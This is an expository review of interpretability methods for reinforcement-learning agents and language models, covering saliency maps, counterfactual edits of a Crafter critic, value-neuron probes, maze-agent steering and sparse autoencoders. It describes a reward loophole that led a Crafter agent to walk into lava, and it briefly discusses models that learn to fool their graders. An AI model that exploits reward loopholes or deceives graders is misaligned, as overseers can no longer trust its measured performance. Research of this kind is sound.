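In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps showed that several partly trained agents were not tracking the ghosts, so Greydanus and colleagues checked the reward function and found no penalty for being caught. The maps also showed that actors and critics can rely on different parts of a state, so a map of the actor can't replace a map of the critic. In Breakout, the actor depended on the ball and paddle, while the critic depended on the corner of the wall where the agent was tunneling through the bricks.

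Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argue that researchers read too much into saliency maps. In 11 papers that used the maps as evidence, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, only three of which came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some of the 46 claims were impossible to test, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

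Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations by changing the game state. The first was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels, based on a saliency map that was bright around one. If so, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency became weaker on the left and stronger on the right, and moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

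The second test used the maze game Amidar, where the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward in every case, by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed, so the map showed that the score mattered but not how it affected the agent's play.

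In the third test, measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between enemies' saliency and their distance from the player. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect. These results contradicted the researchers' impression that enemies near the player were brighter, which had suggested that the agent had learned to watch for them.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for establishing them. Their results are stronger evidence against the explanations than against the maps. A network may respond differently to tunnels on the left and on the right, in which case the map was accurate even though the explanation about aiming was wrong.

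Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested saliency maps without relying on human interpretation. They compared five occlusion-type methods on DQN agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 states per game. One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that stays the same after the weights are replaced can't be showing what the network learned. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, all five methods depended on the learned weights, but the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended on them only slightly. Huber and colleagues proposed a modification to fix this.

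A second test started with a fully covered screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the map is right, the network's output should quickly return towards its original level. Huber and colleagues ran the test separately for the chosen action's Q-value, which mostly reflects how good the state is, and for its advantage. The methods' performance differed considerably between the two. A map that explains an agent's choice well may therefore be a poor guide to why the agent gives the state a high value. Partly covered screens are also unlike anything in training, so the network's outputs in this test may be unreliable.

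A map can pass the random-weights test and still be uninformative. The gradient maps that Jucys and colleagues made for VPT passed, but they showed the agent focusing only slightly more on a real tree than on a villager it mistook for one, so they gave little warning that it would attack the villager.

Newer work has tried to use measurements instead of impressions. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) used two attribution methods to compare five CoinRun agents during training and reports that agents rewarded for curiosity had broader and more changeable attention. The evidence is weak because each agent trained for 1 million steps on ten levels, far fewer than the earlier CoinRun team needed to find readable features, and Pandev didn't test the attribution maps by editing the game or the network. Pandev also describes the DQN agent's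 attention as narrow in one part of the paper and broad in another, which is the kind of subjectivity that Atrey and colleagues criticised.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to turn saliency maps from an exploratory tool into a systematic way to study agents. It repeats its key results with gradient-based and occlusion-type methods, so the results are less likely to be artifacts of one technique. Even when the methods agree, a person can still misinterpret what a bright region represents to the agent. Testing an interpretation requires changing the object in that region and observing how the agent's output changes.

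## How does the value change when one thing in the state is changed?

An inspector can test what an attribution suggests by making a counterfactual edit, which changes one thing in a state and holds the rest fixed, and recording how the predicted value changes. Michaud and colleagues made edits of this kind by hand to produce their images with two goals.

Suppose the corridor has a locked door between states 4 and 5, and the key lies in state 1. With γ = 0.9, the value in state 4 is 1 if the agent holds the key. Without the key, the agent first has to walk six steps to state 1 and back, so the value is 0.9⁶, or 0.53. Taking the key away therefore lowers the value by 0.47. If there is no door, taking the key away doesn't change the value. A critic that shows this pattern responds to the combination of key and door rather than to keys in general.

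### Expected orderings

A single edit proves little, because a critic's errors vary from state to state. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, repeat the edit over thousands of states and count how often the critic agrees with a prediction:

1. Choose a set of states with some property, such as a diamond in front of the agent.
2. Make several edited versions of each state.
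3. Use knowledge of the environment to predict which version should have the highest value, or how all the versions should rank.
4. Run every version through the critic with its weights frozen, and count a success if the whole prediction holds.

The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of states. Only the order matters, so a difference of 0.001 counts the same as a difference of 1.

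They applied the test to an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and has to keep up its food, water and energy. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) defines the rewards. The player receives 1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode, plus 0.1 for each health point regained and minus 0.1 for each one lost. Many achievements depend on others. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace.

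Naderi and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that runs up to 250 times faster (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024, *Craftax*). Their agent observes 1,345 numbers instead of an image. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) lists what these numbers encode: the contents of the 7 × 9 tiles around the player, 12 inventory entries, levels for health, food, water and energy, and a few details such as the direction the player faces. This makes exact edits possible. Replacing a diamond with stone changes one number from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, without adding stray edges as a grey square does in an image.

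The agent trained with PPO for 100 billion steps. The tests use a copy saved at 10 billion steps, when further training had begun to bring smaller gains. This copy played 10,000 new episodes, with a median length of 632 steps, and collected a diamond in 35.0% of them.

### What the critic responded to

The critic's value was high at the start of an episode, fell quickly as the agent unlocked achievements and stayed near zero for most of the remaining time. This is reasonable because each achievement gives a reward only once. But the agent has no memory, and its observation doesn't list unlocked achievements, so the critic had to estimate progress from something else. Naderi and colleagues suspected that it used the inventory. When they added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe one after another to an empty inventory, the value generally fell.

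To test this more widely, they took one observation from 20% of the way through each episode and another from 80%, and swapped the inventories. They predicted that the late inventory would lower the value in both observations. Tools probably lower the value because having one is a sign of rewards already collected. An inspector who saw only the lower value might think that training had taught the agent to avoid tools.

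For the diamond test, they chose the step just before the first diamond of an episode, when the agent faced the diamond and carried an iron pickaxe. They made versions of this state with and without the pickaxe, and with and without diamonds. They removed diamonds by turning every visible one into stone. The version with both the pickaxe and diamonds should have the highest value. They left out 21 states in which the agent carried enough material to make another iron pickaxe, because the critic might then expect a reward for making it. The iron test used the same design with a stone pickaxe, and left out 3,281 states for the same reason. For plants, which the agent can eat only when ripe, they changed the tile in front of the agent from ripe to unripe.

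The water test measured how much visible water adds to the value. It took states from five steps before the agent drank, set health to 2 or 9 and the water level to 0 or 9, and either kept the visible water or replaced it with grass. The extra value should be positive and largest when health and water are both low. The food test did the same with cows.

The paper gives no chance levels, but they follow from the design of each test.

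| Prediction | Cases | Critic agreed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe is highest of four | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe is highest of four | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Ripe plant is above unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Late inventory lowers value in both observations | 10,000 | 89.06% | 25–50% |
| Water adds most at low health and low water | 9,473 | 82.25% | 23% |
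| Cows add most at low health and low food | 9,692 | 83.24% | 23% |

If a critic ranked four versions at random, the right one would come first a quarter of the time. A random critic would satisfy both inequalities in the inventory test 25% of the time if they are independent, but 50% of the time if an inventory always shifts the value in the same direction. For water and cows, suppose the four amounts of extra value are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative. The right one is the largest with probability 1/4, and the largest is positive with probability 15/16, so both hold with probability 15/64, or 23%.

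All six results are far above chance, but random ranking is an easy baseline to beat. A critic that added one bonus for any visible diamond and another for any iron pickaxe would pass the diamond test every time without learning that the two belong together. Naderi and colleagues can answer that extra items usually lower this critic's values. If the pickaxe also lowers the value when no diamond is in view, a critic that only added separate effects would rate the diamond without the pickaxe highest and fail the test. The direct check, as in the key and door example, is whether the pickaxe adds more to the value when there is a diamond than when there isn't, and the same four values would be enough to compute this.

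The water and food tests have the lowest success rates, but they are better evidence that the critic combines information. If it only added up separate effects, water would add the same amount of value in all four conditions, and the critic would fail every time. The critic responded more consistently to thirst than to the way low health makes thirst more dangerous. At low health, water added more value for a thirsty agent than for a fully supplied one in 98.47% of states. For thirsty agents, water added more value at low health than at full health in only 85.63% of states.

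The size of a difference in value can be informative even when the ordering of the states is not. A ripe plant was worth 0.652 more than an unripe one on average, while the reward for eating a plant for the first time is 1. The difference may be smaller than the reward partly because an unripe plant can ripen later, and partly because the critic can't distinguish an agent that has already eaten a plant from one that hasn't.

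### Why the agent walked into lava

The agent ended 69.0% of the 10,000 episodes by walking into lava. The share was 78.0% in episodes where it had collected a diamond and 64.2% in the others. According to Naderi and colleagues, entering lava ended the episode without negative reward, while an agent that starved or lost a fight received a reward of -0.1 for each health point it lost.

Under these rules, ending the episode can give the highest return. Take an agent with full health that has unlocked every achievement. The only reward left is 0.1 for regaining a health point, and the agent has to lose one first. If it loses the point at step D and regains it at a later step U, the two rewards add up to

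−0.1γᴰ⁻¹ + 0.1γᵁ⁻¹

This is negative because the gain comes later, so discounting shrinks it more. With γ = 0.99, a point lost on the next step and regained 26 steps later comes to −0.1 + 0.077 = −0.023. Starvation reduces the return much more. In the original game's code, which Hafner (2021) published, an agent that has run out of food, water or energy loses a health point every 16 steps. Losing all nine points at that rate comes to about −0.44 after discounting, compared with 0 for lava.

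Entering lava can be worthwhile for the agent even when achievements remain. Because of discounting, a diamond that the agent is certain to collect in 300 steps is worth only about 0.05 now, half the penalty for losing one health point on the next step.

The states just before the agent entered lava fit this explanation. Food, water or energy was at two or below in 99.2% of them, but health was still full in 57.2%, so most of the losses were still to come. The critic's value was negative in 71.84% of these states. A step into lava gives a reward of 0 and leads to a final state with a value of 0, so its TD error is −V(s). If V(s) is −0.2, the error is +0.2, and PPO makes the step more likely. In the other 28% of states, the value was zero or higher, so the TD error was zero or negative and would not make the step more likely.

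The 71.84% is hard to interpret without a comparison. Values were near zero for most of the late game, so small errors could have made many of them negative even in states where the agent stayed away from lava. An accurate critic would also give a value of 0 to a state from which the agent always steps straight into lava. A negative value therefore means the agent sometimes did something else there, or the critic was wrong.

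A state value also doesn't show which action is fatal. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) describes an agent in a different lava game, one step before its death. The Q-value of the fatal action had fallen to −0.007 by late in training, but the state's value reached 0.760 because the agent could still have stepped away.

### The effect of a death penalty

Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with an extra reward of −2 for any death, including death in lava, but not for reaching the time limit. This agent no longer ended its episodes in lava, and it collected diamonds and ate plants significantly more often. The penalty gives the agent a reason to survive even when there is nothing left to collect, because delaying death by 100 steps reduces the discounted penalty from 2 to 0.73.

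The comparison rests on one training run for each agent, and the runs also differed in their learning rates. The rate fell gradually over 10 billion steps for the agent with the penalty and over 100 billion for the other, so at 10 billion steps the agent with the penalty had finished its schedule while the other was a tenth of the way through. This difference might explain some of the improvement on the hardest achievements, but it is much less likely to explain why the lava deaths stopped.

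Another group's results support the link to the missing penalty. *CrafterDojo* (2025) trained agents with memory in the same game. Without a death penalty, the agents ended episodes early once they could unlock nothing more. With a penalty of 10, they survived longer and scored higher.

The rewrite may have introduced the loophole by accident. Hafner gave death no penalty of its own because the reward already counted lost health. In Hafner's code, lava sets health to zero, so an agent that enters it at full health loses 0.9, about twice the discounted loss from starving. Naderi and colleagues report no such loss in Craftax-Classic, and the documentation for EnvPool, a library that runs the game, lists lava and death as separate ways for a Craftax-Classic episode to end. Matthews and colleagues don't mention lava in their list of differences from the original. Someone who had checked the agent's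 incentives against the original rules could have missed the problem.

None of the six orderings involves lava. The way episodes ended and the plot of the critic's values revealed the behaviour. Replacing visible lava with stone in states where supplies were low could still have tested the explanation. If the critic had learned that lava offers a way to avoid further losses, the value should fall.

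### Where the test can mislead

The sampling error of each success rate is below one percentage point, but this accounts only for which states were sampled. The main agent came from a single training run, and another run might produce a critic that behaves differently. The choice of states also favours the critic, because the diamond, iron and plant tests use moments just before the agent succeeded. They show what the critic had learned about rewards one step away, but not whether it treats a diamond across a lake as reachable, or what it predicts in the 65% of episodes without a diamond.

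Every edit must replace what it removes with something else. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that stone is not a neutral substitute for diamond or iron, since the agent can mine it too. Grass is not neutral either, because the agent can walk on it and zombies live there. Replacing a lake with grass removes a place to drink and adds a possible danger, so some of the extra value they attribute to water might come from the absence of grass. Repeating the test with sand or stone would show how much the choice of replacement affects the result.

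Some edited states may also never occur in play. For example, swapping inventories can leave an agent without a pickaxe deep inside a mountain, in a tunnel it would have needed one to dig. The critic never trained on such a state, so its output there is an extrapolation.

Common resources are hard to test because removing them changes too much else. Removing all the stone from a mountain, for instance, would change most of the screen. Iron and diamond are easier to test because they replace only 3% and 0.5% of stone tiles in this game, according to *SCALAR* (2026), so removing them changes little else in view. Naderi and colleagues also found that the critic usually gave a lower value to stone with a wood pickaxe than to stone without one, which they attribute to its reliance on the inventory. But an agent without a pickaxe can still earn the reward for making one, so the critic may be right.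 A low success rate can therefore result from the experimenter expecting the wrong ordering.

Reward shaping can also change an ordering. Crafter's reward contains no shaping potential, but adding one that is high for agents with pickaxes could make the critic fail the diamond test without changing the best policy.

### Is this a world model?

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model, meaning that it learned how the environment works as a by-product of predicting reward. They contrast this with a critic that merely associates diamonds with reward. But a critic could also learn to associate reward with the combination of a diamond and an iron pickaxe, without representing mining. When the agent faced a diamond during training, reward often followed if it had the pickaxe and never followed directly if it didn't.

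The edits establish that changes to the observation cause changes in the critic's output. Removing the pickaxe, for example, makes the predicted value fall, but this doesn't show that the critic represents the pickaxe as the cause of anything in the game.

A world model in the usual sense can predict what happens next, while a critic outputs only one number. The corridor's table orders states 1 to 4 correctly but doesn't show where a step to the right leads. If the reward moved to state 1, an agent with a model of the corridor could work out the new values, but an agent with only the table would have to relearn them. Nobody has tested the Crafter critic in this way.

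The results do support the narrower claim that the critic's predictions depend on combinations of objects and needs that matter under the game's rules. In tests on earlier checkpoints, the success rate of an ordering rose as the agent learned to complete the corresponding achievement, so the agreement came from training rather than from how the edits were made.

### Letting a network choose the edit

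Researchers used counterfactual states before this study, mostly to explain policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2021 method by Druce and colleagues that also used changes fixed in advance, which can test only what the experimenter thought of.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, start with a different action and look for a state that would lead to it. The user picks an action that the agent didn't take, and a generative network produces a similar game screen on which the agent would take it. Comparing the two screens suggests what the choice depended on. The system includes an encoder that compresses the screen and a generator that draws a new one, as Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) describe in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*.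 Researchers could apply the same idea to a critic by searching for the most similar screen with a negative value.

With a generated screen, the user doesn't need to guess which object matters but can't control what changes. In one Ms. Pac-Man example, the generated screen left out Ms. Pac-Man. A later method, *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023), kept her and placed her safely in the left part of the maze. Its user study found that generated screens can help people understand an agent's strategy, but also identified shortcomings.

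In a game made of tiles, an inspector could search for edits without a generative network. Crafter's view has 63 tiles and 17 types of terrain, so there are only 63 × 16 = 1,008 ways to replace one tile, and the critic can evaluate them all. The search would include changing tiles to lava, even if no one had thought to test that. Some of the resulting states would be impossible, and the search would miss effects that depend on several changes at once.

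## Can value signals be found inside a network?

The Crafter experiments needed a critic to evaluate each edited state, but many agents don't have one. An inspector can still look for value in the activations, the numbers that a network computes while producing its output.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. To look for a value signal, researchers run the agent for many episodes, record one layer's activations in each state along with the rewards that follow, and train the probe to predict the return. They then test whether it predicts returns in new episodes, because a probe with thousands of inputs can fit its training data by chance.

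If a probe predicts value accurately, that shows only that the network's activations contain enough information to work out the value. Suppose a small network controls the corridor agent and always outputs "step right". If some of its activations encode the agent's position, a probe can learn to output 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for states 1 to 4, because the position determines the value. The network itself doesn't need to compute a value, because it steps right in every state. A more flexible probe is more likely to mislead in this way because it can do more of the calculation itself.

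To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations while the network runs and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. They might set some activations to zero, add a fixed list of numbers to them, or replace them with activations from another state. The CoinRun weight edits served the same purpose. Each test needs a control, because almost any large change can damage a network.

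### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value signals in language models that have no critic. Xu and colleagues defined the value of an unfinished answer as the model's chance of completing it correctly, as Wang and colleagues did in their experiments. The probe took as input a hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer computes at one point in the text. Xu and colleagues call each position in this list a neuron.

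The probe was trained by TD learning and tested on new questions, before the model had written any of its answer. The test measure, AUC, is the probability that the probe gives a higher prediction to a question the model will get right than to one it will get wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5.

Next, they ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The AUC hardly fell, even with less than 1% of the neurons left. They call the remaining ones value neurons.

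The predictions were only moderately good. Across four models and two sets of questions, the average AUC was 0.67 for value neurons, 0.60 for an earlier method that uses the whole hidden state, and 0.52 for asking the model how confident it was. Question length alone gave 0.62, and on the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both sets. The comparison also slightly favours the value neurons, because their score comes from whichever degree of pruning worked best. Predictions made after the model had finished its answer were better, with an AUC that mostly stayed above 0.8.

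Xu and colleagues intervened on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero and measured the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The unmodified model scored 75.2%.

| Neurons set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
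| Random neurons | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Top neurons from a probe for the next token | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Neurons picked by Wanda, a method for shrinking networks | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

Xu and colleagues repeated the layer 2 test on other tasks. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on school-level maths problems and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. It changed much less on two sets of factual questions, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. They suggest that the neurons may therefore be specific to reward.

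Answer length could also explain this pattern, because a maths solution runs to hundreds of words while a factual answer may need only a few. If zeroing the neurons gave each word a 0.2% chance of derailing the answer, it would spoil 45% of 300-word solutions but only 1% of five-word answers. The factual test also covered only layer 2, where the damage to maths was smallest. A test in layer 5, where maths accuracy fell almost to zero, would be more informative.

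Xu and colleagues claim causal evidence in their abstract, but later describe the interventions as preliminary and name two possible confounds. One is that value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations. Zeroing a large activation changes the hidden state more than zeroing a small one, so it could lower accuracy whatever the neuron represents. As a check, they tested four known kinds of unusually large or influential components in layer 2. The most damaging of these interventions lowered accuracy on MATH500 to 65.8%, compared with 37.0% for value neurons. This makes the confound less likely in layer 2, but the Wanda result shows that layer 3 is easier to damage, even with a method that doesn't look for reward. A closer control would zero random neurons with activations as large as those of the value neurons.

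The other confound is instability, since probes trained on different answers might select different neurons. Xu and colleagues compared a model with a version of it that had gone through reinforcement learning. The overlap they report means that the two sets of top neurons shared about 44% of their members. That is well above the 1% expected by chance, but more than half of each set still differed. They also credit Nell Watson's independent, pre-registered replication with improving their understanding of the results, but they don't give its findings.

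Xu and colleagues named their "dopamine neurons" after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. To find these neurons, they split each answer into paragraphs and estimated the value at each break by having the model finish the answer several times. If a paragraph raised the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, for example, its TD error was about 0.5. They then trained a second probe to predict these errors, and a small share of the model's neurons was again enough.

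In the examples Xu and colleagues show, the activity of one neuron in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. But even when they used only paragraphs with a TD error above 0.3 or below −0.3, the rank correlation between predicted and actual errors averaged only 0.28 (1 would be a perfect ranking) across the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. With a threshold of 0.1, it was 0.15.

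The probe was still useful for choosing between possible next paragraphs. Using it to choose among four candidates at each step gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500 across three models, compared with 66.1% for a random choice and 67.3% for the best alternative method. The PPO critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested was close to random at a similar task. A probe may therefore capture information that a critic does not, although the models and problems differed.

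Xu and colleagues also report that zeroing value neurons in earlier layers disrupted the dopamine neuron's pattern, while zeroing random neurons didn't. But this test removed 20% of the neurons and followed only one dopamine neuron, so it is weak evidence that value neurons and dopamine neurons form a single system.

### Value or confidence?

A probe that predicts whether a model's answer is correct might be detecting a value function or just the model's confidence. Here both estimate the chance that the answer is correct, so the signal is also an estimate of the expected return.

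It is harder to tell whether the model acts to increase the signal, as it would if the signal represented a goal. A model could use an estimate of its chance of success to decide when to check a step, without choosing its words to raise that estimate. The large overlap between models before and after reinforcement learning suggests that much of the signal was there before any reward for correct answers.

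The fall in accuracy doesn't show that a value signal has been found, because a model also needs representations unrelated to reward. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed a small set of features related to arithmetic, and maths accuracy also fell substantially.

A better test would separate reward from correctness. For example, researchers could reward a model for wrong answers and see whether the value neurons follow the reward or the correctness of the answer. The rewarded behaviour should have as few other associations for the model as possible, because a signal that appears to follow reward might be following one of those associations. Andy describes in *How's it going?* how rewarding a model for bad code seems to make it worse in general, because the model associates bad code with other kinds of badness.

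Researchers could also change the signal gradually instead of deleting it. If the model pursues a high value, lowering the signal halfway through a solution should make the model abandon that solution more often. Xu and colleagues list steering the neurons as a next step.

The choice of label is the main limitation for a safety inspection. If a model learned to fool its grader, a probe trained to predict correctness would give low values to the answers that fooled the grader, even though they earned reward. The inspector would have to train the probe on the reward the model received, or guess what else the model might be pursuing.

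### Changing where maze agents go

In a maze, the possible goals are places, so we can easily see whether an intervention changes where the agent heads. In 2023, a research team studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that controlled a mouse searching for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right of the maze. When the researchers put cheese anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right split, the mouse reached the cheese 69.1% of the time.

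The team ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square, and recorded the activations of a layer about halfway through. They subtracted the activations without cheese from those with cheese and called the result, a list of 32,768 numbers, the cheese vector. If a layer had only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the vector would be (1, 1).

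They then subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every step. At the starting square, this just reproduces the activations of a maze without cheese, so the interesting results come from the rest of the maze. In tests on 100 mazes, the subtraction made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Replacing the vector with random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent instead.

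Other tests suggest that this edit mostly hid the cheese from the rest of the network rather than removing a desire for it. Adding the vector had little effect, which makes sense if the network had already detected the cheese. A vector from one maze usually failed in another, but often worked if the cheese was within two squares of its position in the first maze. The edited mouse often behaved just as it did when there was no cheese.

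The team also found that 11 of the layer's 128 channels had high activations at the position of the cheese. Setting a single activation in one of these channels to a large positive value often drew the mouse to the corresponding place in the maze. This worked better for some places than others. One of the researchers estimated, without a formal test, that changing about 11 activations would draw the mouse to the top left half the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time.

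Replacing the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze changed behaviour little if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and more if it wasn't, so the channels seem to carry the cheese's location. Readers questioned whether this counts as motivation, since a channel that encodes where the cheese is looks more like a belief. The researchers replied that motivation has to consist of simpler computations, and that these channels belong to the part of the network that attracts the mouse to cheese. Both descriptions fit the experiments. But an agent trained to avoid cheese would also need its location, so finding such a channel doesn't show whether the agent treats cheese as good or bad.

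A later project studied an agent with several targets. In the game Heist, the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks and reach a gem. The researcher built a test maze with no locks and one item in each of four arms. The agent could take any item first, but 93% of the time it started with the blue key, as it had learned to do in training.

Adding the same number to every activation in one layer changed the agent's target. In the last convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made it go to the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way through the maze, but it more often collected nothing when the number was at its most extreme values. The gem was harder to target, with a success rate of 50% in the first layer and 3% in the last. There was no reliable way to predict which number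 would lead to which item.

The researcher traced this effect to negative activations, which marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode as the agent collected the items. Adding a positive number may therefore make the activations resemble those of a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. If so, the intervention changed the network's record of its progress without changing its preferences. This doesn't explain why subtracting a number led the agent to the red key.

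The best evidence for the explanation comes from setting activations to zero in chosen regions of the maze. The agent then avoided those regions in every test, although the paths were still open. Zero is within the normal range of activations, but most of the successful changes to single activations in this project used values more extreme than 99.9% of those that occur in normal play, so they may work in ways the network never uses.

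### Sparse autoencoders

The Heist agent used the same channels for all its targets but activated them at a different level for each. Many networks also use one unit for several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate such mixtures by representing a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

It has two parts. An encoder turns the activations x into a longer list of feature strengths z, and a decoder uses z to rebuild an approximation x̂. Training minimises

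‖x − x̂‖² + β(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. The designer picks β to balance the two. Some versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

In the earlier example, one unit is active for coins and walls and the other for coins and enemies. A coin gives the activations (1, 1), a wall (1, 0) and an enemy (0, 1). A sparse autoencoder could learn one feature for each object, with every feature's direction scaled to length 1. It can rebuild (1, 1) from the coin feature with a strength of 1.41, or from the wall and enemy features with strengths that add up to 2. The penalty is smaller for the coin feature, so the autoencoder uses that one. This is correct when there is a coin on the screen, but a wall next to an enemy gives the same activations, so the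 coin feature would be active then too.

Sparse autoencoders didn't separate the Heist agent's targets. Individual features still responded to several targets at different strengths, as the original channels did. The researcher concludes that the network itself represents its targets this way. Alternatively, this kind of autoencoder may have trouble separating concepts that differ only in strength along the same direction.

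In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text. In a game described in its prompt, Llama chose left or right to reach one of two states, chose again, and received points. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could improve only by using the results of earlier rounds, which were included in the prompt. Over 30 rounds, Llama often found the best choices, and a Q-learning model predicted its choices better than a model that considered only immediate rewards.

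They trained a separate autoencoder for each of the model's 80 blocks of layers and searched for features that followed the TD errors of the Q-learning model. The best match was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58, so it accounted for about a third of the variation. Setting this feature to zero made the model play significantly worse and less like a Q-learner. Reversing and amplifying it weakened the signals for Q-values and TD errors in later blocks.

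As a control, Demircan and colleagues zeroed the feature in the same block that correlated least with the TD error, and the model's play didn't become less like Q-learning. This is a weak control, because a feature that is almost never active would have the lowest correlation and the least effect. A feature that is just as active but unrelated to TD errors would make a fairer comparison.

In a second task, the model read the moves of Q-learning agents on a 5 × 5 grid and predicted what they would do next. It predicted better when the prompt gave the true rewards than when it gave random ones. Some features had correlations of at least 0.75 with the agents' TD errors, and setting four of them to zero made the predictions significantly worse. These TD errors belonged to the agents in the text, not to the model, so an inspector who finds a value signal in a language model must also find out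 whose value it represents. The signal may not concern reward, since TD learning can also learn which states tend to follow which.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied a sparse autoencoder to reward models. They trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of responses, each with one preferred over the other, mostly to teach safe behaviour. The autoencoder learned 16,384 features. To find the relevant ones, they compared each feature's total activation over the preferred responses, h⁺, with its total over the rejected ones, h⁻:

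s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top features for their relevance to safety, leaving the 32 that received the highest rating. In a check on 500 random features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points out of five.

Agreement about ratings doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are right. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful material. But its reported score is 0.59, and a positive score should mean the feature was more active in the preferred, safer responses. The feature might respond to refusals that mention the harm, or the score may be missing a minus sign.

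Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to find the training pairs that contributed most to safety. When they reversed the preferences in a small share of these pairs and trained new reward models, the models' safety scores fell substantially, with almost no effect on ordinary chat. Removing the lowest-scoring pairs improved safety. The features therefore identify influential training data. But the experiment changed only the training data, so it doesn't show that the original reward model used the features to compute its scores.

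*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to a small network trained with an actor-critic algorithm. The agent plays a game in which each shape belongs in one of four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines the correct bucket, and the agent learns only whether the game accepts each move. It usually tried one rule first and switched if the game rejected the move. One feature was active when the agent opened by placing a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time because it is correct under only one of the rules.

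To measure how well features matched concepts, Tan and colleagues selected those that were right at least 80% of the time. For each of the four buckets, at least one selected feature was active in every decision that involved it. However, when any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51% of the time on average, because each feature added its own false alarms. Part of the match with actions may come from the training method, which rewarded the autoencoder for predicting the agent's choices. The study didn't alter any features to see whether the agent's behaviour changed, and the concepts it tested were shapes, buckets and strategies, so it doesn't show whether the agent represented how good a state was.

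Sparse autoencoders are also hard to compare across training. If researchers train a separate autoencoder for each saved copy of a model, feature 500 in one has no connection with feature 500 in the next. Du and colleagues avoided this by training a single autoencoder on activations from a language model before, during and after reinforcement learning on maths problems, so they could measure how much each feature had changed.

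Most of the change was in about ten features near the end of the network. The features that grew stronger were mainly for arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and other formatting, while those for the objects and units in the problems became weaker. Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. The share of correct answers in any format changed only modestly, but it rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 further training steps, so longer training also improved the model's reasoning.

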